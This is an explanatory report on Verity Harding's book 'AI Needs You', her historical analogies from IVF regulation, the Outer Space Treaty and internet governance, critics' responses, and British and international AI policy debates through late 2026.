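# Verity Harding on AI governance: "AI Needs You", the arms race framing and existential risk

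## Harding's career and the argument of "AI Needs You"

Verity Harding is a British specialist in technology policy. She was the first global head of policy at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and she now directs the AI and Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO) at the University of Cambridge. Her book *AI Needs You*, published in March 2024, is about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions through which societies decide how people may build and use artificial intelligence.

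Since leaving DeepMind, Harding has argued that democratic societies can and should set limits on AI, that rival states, above all the United States and China, can cooperate on it, and that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts people from nearer harms. She draws on her reading of twentieth-century history and her experience working in government and then at a very large technology company.

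### From Westminster to DeepMind

Harding read modern history at Oxford and began her career as a special adviser (a political appointee who serves a minister personally) to Nick Clegg, then Britain's deputy prime minister. She covered home affairs and justice; the Bennett School of Public Policy's profile, *Verity Harding*, describes her focus as national security. She moved to Google in 2013. As its head of security policy in Europe, she handled online extremism and encryption, according to the University of Cambridge's biography, *Verity Harding*.

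She took over policy at DeepMind in April 2016, and in 2017 co-founded the company's research and ethics unit, which studied AI's effects on society. She also helped to found the Partnership on AI, which brings AI companies together with academics and civil society. In a tribute on her website, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, credits her with "a vital role" in creating it. In 2018 and 2019 she sat on the network of AI experts at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The network drew up the first AI principles agreed between governments, which the G20 group of large economies then adopted. So when she says that states can agree on rules for AI, she is partly describing her own work.

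Harding's biographies don't say when she left DeepMind. The Jesus College, Cambridge page *Verity Harding* lists her as a research associate "on secondment from DeepMind", so for a time she worked at Cambridge while still employed by the company. She founded her consultancy in 2022. The University of Cambridge credits her with a decade at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding* credits her with more than a decade. Counting from 2013, either figure suggests she left in 2023 or a little later. By September 2023, TIME magazine listed only her Cambridge post. She probably left in stages between 2022 and 2023.

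Jesus College describes Harding's research during the secondment as a study of how societies had governed earlier technologies, which is the subject of *AI Needs You*. At least some of the groundwork for the book therefore dates from when she was still a DeepMind employee.

### Her interests

Harding now runs AIxGEO at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, formerly the Bennett Institute. She also owns and leads Formation Advisory, a consultancy through which, according to the Bennett School, she advises leading chief executives and public figures on AI strategy. The firm lists four associates and an operations manager, all of whom joined between 2024 and 2026.

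Formation Advisory's published testimonials give some idea of its clients. OpenAI's head of UK policy praises the firm's grasp of British policy. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture co-founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, used the firm as an adviser in the first year of its AI2050 programme. A strategic adviser to Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, thanks the firm for briefing Meta's policy leadership on the history of AI ethics and for helping with persuasion too, by helping it "develop impactful messaging for our policy audiences".

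Readers should know about these interests and her years at Alphabet, because someone who sells advice to AI companies has a reason not to alienate them. But her interests don't all favour those companies. She has also advised UK Music, the trade body for the British music industry, whose chief executive says AI brings challenges as well as opportunities. Her book's central claim, that the people building AI should not be the ones to decide what it is for, is also unflattering to OpenAI and Meta. The interests matter most for narrower judgements, such as how far companies can be trusted to restrain themselves or how much new regulation AI needs.

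They also bear on the book's reception. The endorsements that Princeton University Press prints for *AI Needs You* include one from Clegg, who was Harding's boss in government and whose team at Meta used her firm, and one from another Meta employee. The Cambridge academics Diane Coyle and Stephen Cave also commend it. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, chose it for McKinsey's recommended reading of 2024, which Harding's biographies mention. This is normal for a trade book, but it means that the independent reviews carry more weight. Those were also friendly. Gaby Hinsliff in the *Guardian* agreed that the public should get a say, and Sue Halpern in the *New York Review of Books* called the book "an eminently readable examination" of earlier debates over technology.

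### The TIME listing

TIME included Harding in its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI, published on 7 September 2023. Some of her biographies, including the one from the Bennett School of Public Policy, open with this. The magazine divided the list into leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers. The full list in the Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, has her among the 26 entries under "Shapers". On her home page, she quotes TIME as saying that "few people understand the intersection between emerging technology and democracy better".

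TIME's editor in chief described the selection in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023). Editors and reporters spent months collecting hundreds of nominations from dozens of sources, then narrowed them down and interviewed nearly everyone who made the final list. The sources included industry leaders, according to TIME's press release (TIME, 2023), and 43 of the people listed were chief executives or founders. Jacobs described no scoring system or definition of influence, so the list reflects the judgement of informed journalists who had consulted others.

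Jacobs disclosed that TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, as had Salesforce, the company Marc Benioff runs. Meta and Intel were to present events connected with the list, and TIME promoted it in its media kit as a "brand new TIME franchise". Nothing suggests that any of this affected Harding's place, but a ranking that a magazine also sells as a product is weaker evidence than, say, a prize from a jury of specialists.

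The listing shows that by late 2023 people who followed AI closely thought her worth naming. TIME couldn't have been judging her book, which came out six months later. Nor was it endorsing her opinions, since it put her in the same category as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Harding disagrees with them and thinks that such warnings get far too much attention.

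### What the book argues

Harding argues that politics shapes technology. How a new technology affects people depends only partly on what it can do, and partly on what governments fund, forbid and permit, what companies find profitable, and what the public will tolerate. These are choices that, in a democracy, belong to everyone. Princeton University Press describes the question of *AI Needs You* as what, and whom, the technology is for.

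Harding also argues that if the important decisions about AI are about purposes and values, knowing how a neural network works gives nobody a special right to make them. Marshall (2024) reports in *Who's responsible for AI?* that Harding thinks anyone can hold a valid opinion about AI, whatever their level of technical knowledge. In her BCG Henderson Institute interview, she discusses the harm in describing AI as too complex for non-experts. Presumably, the harm is that people who believe this will leave AI to the companies.

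The claim is strongest on questions of values. A parent or a shopkeeper has as much standing as an engineer to say whether the police should be allowed to scan faces in a crowd, or whether a school should let software mark essays. The claim is weaker on questions of fact, such as how often a face-recognition system misidentifies people or whether a laboratory could switch off a system that resisted, because these have answers that a person can get badly wrong. Most real policy involves both kinds of question. Harding's position can accommodate this, since a public that sets the aims can still call on specialists for the facts, but much then depends on how the two groups work together and who decides which questions count as technical.

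Harding (2024), *AI Needs You*, makes its case through history. It has four historical chapters between an opening chapter, "Shadow Self", and a conclusion, and Harding ties each of the four to a principle for AI.

| Chapter | History | Principle for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peace and War | The space race and the Outer Space Treaty | Be peaceful in intent |
| Science and Scrutiny | In vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the Warnock Committee | Embrace limitations |
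| Purpose and Profit | The internet before 11 September 2001 | Put purpose before profit |
| Trust and Terror | The internet after 11 September 2001 | Rest on public trust |

The UN's Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming the Moon and planets and from putting nuclear weapons into orbit. The Warnock Committee, which Harding calls the Warnock Commission, was the British inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984.

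In the first two of Harding's three histories, as she tells them, governments faced a frightening technology and handled it well. Her publisher describes all three as inspiring, but the internet, to which she gives two chapters, is a more mixed case. The BCG Henderson Institute summarises her account of it as a passage "from open ideals to commercialization and surveillance". So she takes her first two principles from successes, and the last two at least partly from things that went wrong.

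A historical success shows that democratic control of a powerful technology is possible, which is worth showing to anyone who thinks politics can't control technology. It doesn't show that such control is likely, or that the conditions behind it still hold. Harding picked her three cases for their lessons, so they can't be used to estimate how often such control succeeds. Her publisher claims only that they point to an "achievable" future.

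The principles are broad. Few people would oppose peaceful intent or public trust, and the real arguments begin when somebody has to set a limit and enforce it. The wording is also ambiguous. The publisher has AI serving "purpose, not profit", which sounds like a rejection of commerce, whereas the BCG Henderson Institute gives "purpose over profit", which only ranks purpose higher. The second version is easier to reconcile with Harding's career and with her advice to business leaders, in the same interview, about their own part in shaping the rules. The histories have to supply the missing detail about who set the limit, by what procedure, and why the people it bound accepted it.

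A paperback followed in September 2025. Perlego's listing of *AI Needs You* (2025) shows a new preface by Harding, then the original chapters, with their titles and order unchanged. She also writes a newsletter with the book's name about AI, politics and culture.

### Why not the atomic bomb

The table leaves out nuclear weapons, the precedent people usually cite for AI. In May 2023, the year before the book came out, hundreds of AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Jacobs recalls. Harding rejects the bomb as the main comparison, more because of how the comparison makes governments behave than for technical reasons.

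An official who thinks of AI as the next atomic bomb will assume that one country will get it first and that coming second would be a disaster. That official will then see limits on AI as handicaps and foreign researchers as spies. Rival governments notice and draw the same conclusion about their own programmes, and the analogy leads to a real arms race. Harding told the BCG Henderson Institute that "we're making it true by using the analogy", and that in an arms race "anything goes in pursuit of winning".

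Harding had made a related complaint in a 2023 University of Cambridge interview, *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?*, objecting to the growing acceptance of AI as a national security battle that somebody must win. She argued that science does best when researchers collaborate across borders, so governments that treat AI as a resource to capture will damage the research they are trying to protect. She added that she had worked in national security and was not naïve about its importance. She also wanted people to ask where the story of AI as a geopolitical weapon came from, and "who it serves".

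The bomb also fits her thesis badly because the United States built it in secret during wartime, and voters had no say until after the government had used it. Readers who take it as the model for AI will expect physicists, generals and heads of state to make the decisions, while those who think of IVF will expect committees, consultation and a vote in Parliament, and may ask for them.

Harding's argument concerns the effects of comparing AI development to an arms race, but the comparison can have bad effects and still be accurate. If Washington and Beijing would compete for military advantage in AI whatever anybody called it, dropping the language would change little, and a government that also became less vigilant might regret it. If the language intensifies the competition, Harding is right that careless talk is part of the danger. Her case depends on language having considerable influence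 over policy, which is a claim about how governments behave and needs its own evidence.

Harding doesn't leave out nuclear weapons entirely. William Hague, the former British foreign secretary, mentions them in his endorsement among the technologies with which the book draws parallels. They are also part of the history she prefers, since the space race grew out of Cold War fears about missiles and the treaty she admires kept nuclear weapons out of orbit. She draws on the nuclear age for its example of bargaining between enemies, but doesn't treat even that as a blueprint. In the Cambridge interview she called a UN treaty on AI unlikely and looked instead to narrower agreements, on climate science or on banning lethal autonomous weapons.

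## Limits set with public consent: the lessons of IVF and the internet

Harding thinks the right limits, set early, help innovation, although technology companies often warn governments that regulation will drive it away. If Parliament rules out the uses of a technology that frighten people most, the public will be readier to accept the rest. Scientists and investors who know what the law allows can also plan years ahead without fearing that the next scandal will bring a ban. Her main evidence is how Britain regulated IVF and research on human embryos, and she also draws on the history of the internet.

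### How Britain regulated embryo research

Louise Brown, the first person conceived through IVF, was born in Oldham in July 1978, and her birth made headlines around the world. Doctors had fertilised an egg in a laboratory and placed the embryo in her mother's womb. The same technique gave scientists embryos to study, and no British law limited how long they could keep one or what they could do with it. Supporters of the research hoped to learn about infertility and inherited disease, while opponents thought it meant experimenting on human beings. Harding sees in those debates the worries people now have about AI, including worries about corporate influence and about "what it means to be a human".

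In July 1982 the government set up the Warnock Committee. Its sixteen members included doctors and a leading embryologist, Anne McLaren, but also people from law, social work and theology. They invited evidence from medical bodies, religious groups and the general public, and spent two years on the inquiry.

The members couldn't agree on when an embryo becomes a person, so they asked instead how the law should treat embryos in a country whose citizens disagreed about that. In July 1984 they proposed the fourteen-day rule, which would let scientists do research on an embryo under licence but not keep it alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. They chose that limit partly because a line called the primitive streak, which marks the start of the body's layout, appears at about fifteen days. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call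 it a single individual. Warnock also wanted a number because anyone can count days, whereas a vaguer test would have led to continual argument. Three members still dissented, opposing all embryo research.

Many scientists disliked having any fixed legal limit, and many MPs wanted no embryo research at all. In February 1985 the Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the Ulster Unionist MP Enoch Powell that would have banned it. The bill ran out of time, but the vote frightened researchers, and many came to defend the fourteen-day rule as the realistic alternative to a total ban. Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority that year. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to permit research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November. It made breaking the fourteen-day rule a crime and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority,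 which began licensing clinics and laboratories in August 1991.

Harding argues that this clarity encouraged investment and helped Britain build a strong life sciences industry and a fertility service that has led to some 400,000 births. She calls the law "the most innovative and world-leading scientific regulation of the century". Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore who reviewed her book in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), thinks she "over-eggs it somewhat".

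The rule is still in force. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Framework agreement between DHSC and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026) sets out the regulator's relationship with the government until 2029. But scientists may soon be able to keep embryos alive for longer, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* explains. The council, an independent ethics body, reviewed the limit and in December 2026 recommended extending it to thirty days, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. It had consulted scientists, ethicists and regulators, and held public dialogues that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. Parliament would have to change the Act before the longer limit could apply.

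### How much the IVF case proves

Harding's history shows that regulation and a thriving industry can coexist, but not that the regulation caused the growth. Britain already led the field in 1978, before it had any rules. The United States has a large fertility industry and has never had a comparable national law or regulator. Germany also passed a clear law in 1990, but it banned embryo research, so clarity alone can't explain what happened in Britain. The content of the British law mattered too, because it permitted most of what scientists then wanted to do.

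Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, raises a related doubt in her comments to the Science Media Centre. When Parliament adopted the fourteen-day limit, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than a few days. The rule therefore barely restricted scientists, and they started calling for an extension when going further began to seem feasible. She wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, or only a signal of what the public would accept.

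If she is right, the case is weak evidence that an industry will accept a limit that costs it money, as most limits on AI would. But the rule has since begun to restrict research. In 2016 two teams, one of them in Cambridge, grew embryos for about thirteen days and stopped because of the limit. In the decade since, British scientists have asked for the law to be changed and obeyed it in the meantime. This supports Harding better than the rule's early years do, because scientists kept to the limit even after it got in their way.

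Chesterman also points out that IVF had an unusually clear goal, to help infertile people have a child, and that this made limits on it easier to debate and set. AI has no single purpose. The same model can write a wedding speech, screen job applicants or search for flaws in a bank's software. No single limit like the fourteen-day rule could cover all these uses, so anyone who wants to follow Warnock has to choose a particular use of AI and look for a limit that suits it.

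### The internet, from privatisation to Snowden

The internet began as a research network funded by the US government. In April 1995 the government's National Science Foundation retired the network's central backbone and left private companies to carry the traffic. This helped to determine who would own the internet and profit from it, but there was little public debate. Harding's principle of putting purpose before profit is a response to this history. No government had asked its voters what the internet was for, so the companies that built on it decided, and many chose to collect personal data and sell advertising.

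She is more positive about the internet's address system, the directory that lets a computer find a website by its name. In 1998 the Clinton administration backed the creation of ICANN, a non-profit corporation, to coordinate it. Under ICANN's "multi-stakeholder" governance, governments, companies, engineers and civil society share the rule-making. Harding describes its history as "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms", and offers it as proof that people without great power can run something the whole world depends on.

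The US government kept a contract that gave it oversight of part of ICANN's work, and other states resented this. At a United Nations telecommunications conference in Dubai in December 2012, Russia, China and several Arab states pushed for governments to have more control over the internet. The United States, Britain and dozens of others refused to sign the resulting treaty. The dispute matters to Harding's argument because it shows that a shared system can break up if one state seems to own it, and that government control was a real alternative.

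Six months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents revealing mass surveillance by the American and British governments. The leak made it much harder for the US government to present itself as the internet's neutral guardian. Harding traces today's distrust of technology to these disclosures and to the companies' harvesting of data, and writes that people are now building AI in "an environment of shattered trust". She concludes that when a democracy abuses a technology in secret, its citizens become suspicious of the next one.

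In 2014 the US government said it would give up its oversight of ICANN, provided no other government or intergovernmental body took its place. It let its contract with ICANN lapse on 1 October 2016, despite Republican opposition. Harding admires this as a case of a powerful state giving up control to keep a shared system going, and hopes for a similarly independent international body for AI.

In *How history suggests AI might be regulated*, a review for the left-wing British newspaper the Morning Star, Ruth Aylett finds this the least convincing of Harding's comparisons. ICANN manages internet addresses and has no say over what people do with the internet. It can settle who gets a domain name, but it can't stop the site's owner from spying on visitors. Aylett is right, and this severely limits the example. The part of the internet that ICANN governed well was narrow and technical, and everyone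 involved wanted it to work. Surveillance, addictive design and the sale of personal data developed outside ICANN's remit, and they are much closer to what worries people about AI. Chesterman thinks public utilities such as water and electricity would have been a better example of spreading a technology's benefits widely.

### What Harding wants, and a test on facial recognition

Harding wants governments to limit AI in sensitive areas of life, and to consult many people beyond the engineers who build it when setting those limits. She also asks for patience with legislators. Twelve years passed between Louise Brown's birth and the 1990 Act, and she sees the slow work of reaching agreement as part of why the settlement lasted.

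Live facial recognition would be a good test case for the Warnock procedure. Police point cameras at a street, software compares every passing face with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone the software flags. An inquiry on Warnock's model would have a chair from outside both policing and the software industry, a few specialists, and a larger number of non-specialists. The members would start with facts, such as how often the software flags the wrong person and whether it makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups. Then they would have to decide whether catching suspects justifies scanning everyone else who walks past.

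The hard part would be finding a limit that people who disagree about policing could all accept and that an inspector could check. Parliament might require police to delete any face that doesn't match within a set number of seconds, or restrict watchlists to people suspected of crimes that carry more than a certain prison sentence. Both rules would be as easy to apply as the fourteen-day limit, but the inquiry would need a separate rule on whether police may use the cameras at a protest. Finally, Parliament would put the rules into law and give a regulator the power to grant and withdraw each force's licence.

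The British government has recently done some of this. It ran a ten-week consultation from 4 December 2025, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies* (2026). It also drew on a survey of 3,920 adults and held discussions with under-represented groups. In November 2026 it promised a new law and an independent oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that police will have to use independently tested software and the new body could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules.

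This is close to what Harding asks for, but it differs from Warnock in important ways. The Home Office, which is responsible for policing and enthusiastic about the technology, ran the exercise and wrote the conclusions. It had already invested £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, so the technology was spreading regardless of what the public said. The main limit is also vague. Police may use the cameras only when they believe wanted people could be in the area, which is nearly always true in the middle of a large city.

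William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics. He welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a given use was acceptable. A fixed limit, like the 14-day limit on embryo research, settles such questions in advance. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups had tried to answer some of them in June, when they sent the Home Office a list of the minimum protections they thought necessary.

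The government's evidence of benefit also needs scrutiny from an independent committee. The Home Office credits a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests, and cites a 10.5% fall in crime there from the previous year. The arrests are solid evidence that the cameras find people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence of benefit because the Home Office gives no figures for similar places without cameras.

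### Who has the power to set limits?

Chesterman finds a "great man of history" thread in a book meant to be about ordinary citizens. He says that, in Harding's account, the success of the space race depended on three American presidents, the IVF compromise owed much to the personal qualities of Warnock and Margaret Thatcher, and Al Gore, then a senator, played a similar role for the early internet. If limits on technology need leaders like these, telling the public to get involved won't achieve much without them.

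Harding accepts part of this. One of the first lessons she draws from history is the need for "powerful political leadership", and she complains that America now lacks both the will and the capacity to lead in a way that would benefit the world. ICANN's unglamorous meetings are her best counter-example. The IVF story also involved more ordinary politics than Chesterman's summary suggests. A vote by backbench MPs nearly ended embryo research. Scientists and patients then spent five years persuading Parliament to change its mind, and without them Warnock's report might have come to nothing.

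Chesterman's other objection is harder to answer. He writes that people who use AI have an interest in restraint but no leverage over the companies, which have no interest in limiting their own profits. One customer who gives up a chatbot in protest changes nothing. Harding's histories suggest that people get leverage by acting as voters. Parliament didn't need a boycott by patients or the clinics' permission to regulate the clinics and restrain embryo research. But this only works if governments are willing to act, and Chesterman thinks that most are too afraid of losing investment or falling behind their rivals.

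The Morning Star headed Aylett's review with a complaint about the book's "political blindness". Aylett, who belongs to a university staff union, calls Harding a well-connected establishment figure whose "we" means official society, and notes that she never mentions the labour movement. The criticism is fair and bears on the problem of leverage, because a union is one way for people with little individual power to get some. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of unions, has drafted its own bill on AI at work. Chesterman gives the example of Hollywood's writers, who went on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from replacing them with AI. Harding's argument is compatible with unions and would be stronger if it included them. Despite her reservations, Aylett recommends the book and agrees with its message that people should get involved.

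### British AI regulation in late 2026

Britain is making a law for police cameras but has none for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Its AI Security Institute tests many of these models before release, but only with the companies' agreement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's defences, including the lack of any legal power to inspect a model or halt its release. Much like Harding, the MPs argue that the economy won't get the full benefit of AI unless people trust it, and that decisions about acceptable risk should be made by a government that answers to Parliament.

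The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had gone further in September, calling for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. In its November reply, the government stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Ministers have given several reasons for holding back from legislation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this was overstated, since a developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is probably not committing a crime.

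Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a better argument in December, when he said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, he worried that companies would respond to compulsory testing by keeping their best models out of Britain. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

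This differs from 1990, when Parliament could close a British laboratory that broke the fourteen-day rule. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. How much leverage that gives Parliament depends on whether the companies need British customers more than Britain needs their models. The government hasn't entirely given up on legal powers, and in October it proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

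AI and IVF also differ in speed. A twelve-year process that began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would end in 2034. That might be tolerable for police cameras, but the AI Security Institute has just found that two OpenAI models can break its hardest hacking test, in five hours by Constantin's account. Harding's plea for patience is weakest here. The history of IVF does offer a stopgap. A voluntary authority licensed embryo research from 1985 until the law was ready, and the AI Security Institute does a similar job today. But the scientists of 1985 cooperated after watching MPs vote for a total ban, and AI companies have faced no comparable threat from Parliament.

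Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reports. He hopes the G20 will agree on them in November 2027, though he accepted that some safeguards might have to start sooner. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, a British law may have to wait until those two agree.

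## Cooperation between rivals: the Outer Space Treaty and the AI arms race

Harding believes that the United States and China could agree on limits to AI while continuing to compete over it. Her main evidence is the space race, when the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles pointed at each other but still signed the Outer Space Treaty, which covers the Moon, before either had landed anyone there.

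### Kennedy's two policies

The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957. A rocket that could do that could also carry a warhead to Chicago, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The gap didn't exist, and Harding told the University of Cambridge that a "misleading Cold War narrative" had started the space race. As president, Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to pay for landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. He wanted to beat the Soviets, and privately told the head of NASA that he wasn't otherwise very interested in space.

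In September 1963 Kennedy went to the United Nations, asked why the first flight to the Moon should be a national contest, and proposed that the two countries go together. Moscow didn't take up the offer, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a shared landing without congressional approval, and Kennedy was assassinated that November. The talks on rules for space went better. In October the General Assembly, with both superpowers in favour, called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. In December it adopted a declaration of wider principles, which diplomats turned into the Outer Space Treaty. The treaty opened for signature in January 1967. The race to the Moon continued until Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

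The treaty is good evidence that rivals can reach agreements while remaining rivals. But the White House draws the opposite lesson from the same events. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls on the United States to win in AI "just like we won the space race". Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, American law professors who share Harding's dislike of race talk, point this out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They concede that the metaphor may have suited space, where a flag on the Moon would decide the winner. Harding's alternative to the arms race comes from another race that one side clearly won.

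### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves open

The treaty lets every state explore space freely and bars territorial claims anywhere in space, including on the Moon and planets. It bans states from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. On the Moon and planets, it also bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres.

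The Outer Space Treaty allows many military uses of space. Spy satellites are legal, as are military satellites for communications, navigation and missile warning. The treaty doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit or missiles fired from the ground at satellites. A nuclear missile may cross space on its way to a target, provided it doesn't go into orbit.

Neither superpower gave up much by agreeing not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, because they would have been more expensive, less accurate and harder to control than missiles in silos. Anna Smajdor has a similar doubt about the fourteen-day rule, since it is easy to accept a limit that you have no wish to cross. The Soviet Union even deployed a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, and the United States decided that this did not break the treaty. A limit on frontier AI would be much harder to agree,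 because both governments badly want what they would be limiting.

Checking compliance would be harder too. American spy satellites had disproved the missile gap by late 1961, and satellites later let each side count the other's missiles, which made the arms limits of 1972 possible. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't show what the computers inside are doing. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley takes warnings for AI from the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for banning tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal.

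By this standard, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, Harding's candidate for an early agreement, looks difficult. A drone that waits for a human order can look exactly like one that chooses its own targets. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

One provision of the treaty would suit AI well. Each state must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space and answer for it internationally. Since companies build nearly all frontier AI, a similar rule would oblige governments to control them without requiring a world regulator.

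Aylett, in her Morning Star review, notes that only two powers could then reach space, and that both were stable. Many companies in several countries now build powerful AI models, and some let anyone download them. Chesterman also doubts the space example and thinks weapons controls are a better one. Those controls did require states to give up things they wanted, with mixed results. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. But Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for advanced AI.

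### AIxGEO and its anthology

Harding's Cambridge project, AIxGEO, continues the argument. It exists "to interrogate the framing" of AI as a contest that one superpower must win, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO)*. It does research, brings people together and tries to reach policymakers and the press. In an earlier statement of its aims, the school cited space law, the early internet and the Montreal Protocol as examples of successful cooperation. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, may be a better precedent than space law because it made companies stop selling profitable products.

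The project prepared a short version of a book of essays for a meeting it held at Jesus College, Cambridge, on 13 January 2026. The full anthology, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), came out on 29 June and aims to challenge the idea of AI as a zero-sum competition.

In her essay, Harding accepts that states will compete over AI but objects to the belief that they are in a life-or-death race. Because nobody knows where the finish line is, she writes, the only rule for leaders who believe this will be "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". She doesn't think there is a finish line after which one country will have won. Even if there were, she adds, "isolationism and nationalism will not make AI safer, or any nation stronger". Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes these passages and reports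 that she wants policymakers to think of the space race instead.

Another contributor, the historian of war Lawrence Freedman, shows that domestic pressures can trap states in competitions as much as real needs can, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, draws on Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence when they grow complacent about technology. The economist Diane Coyle suggests in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) that people mistake a fight between companies for one between nations. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese and compete for market share, but it doesn't follow that their countries can only gain at each other's expense.

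### How the framing is supposed to do harm

Harding gave her fullest account of how AI came to be seen as an arms race in Khalili's *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (WIRED, 8 July 2026). When she briefed politicians for DeepMind between 2016 and 2020, she thought countries should deal with AI's risks together. Over time she heard more talk of a battle between the West and China, which she attributes to two groups. Some people sincerely believed that AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so democracies should control it. Others wanted to avoid regulation and used China as an argument against it: "If you regulate us, you let China win." The comparison with the Cold War caught on after ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when governments were thinking about borders because of the pandemic and weapons because of the war in Ukraine.

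Harding argues that governments that accept the comparison start using whatever they control against each other, withholding chips, minerals or scientists. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, in which each state's defensive measures look like threats to the other and both end up less safe. Officials also lose the habit of cooperating, and Harding compares cooperation to a muscle that withers without use. Smaller states, which import most of their AI, conclude that they must side with one superpower. She expects this to lead to "a lot of vassal states", excessive government control of AI, and systems that are less safe because nobody worked together on safety.

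In her view, the laboratories gain from this because it makes AI sound so powerful and strange that only its makers could manage it. She told WIRED that the major laboratories are complicit in the change of rhetoric, although her own consultancy displays praise from OpenAI's head of UK policy. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic's warnings about AI deserve attention but shouldn't become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

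There is good evidence that companies have used the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests on powerful models, would let China take the lead in AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its submission on the AI Action Plan, and cited it to argue for looser copyright rules on training data.

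The argument's effect on what governments did is harder to show. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated reason was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

### A coalition of middle powers

In 2023, Harding saw little hope of a UN treaty and wanted governments to use existing bodies, such as the OECD, instead of starting new ones. That approach relied on the superpowers taking part in good faith. By 2026, she was instead calling for a coalition of middle powers that could bargain with the superpowers. In WIRED, she gave the example of a coalition of Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain. India would bring its scale, Britain its talent and start-ups, and Canada its critical minerals.

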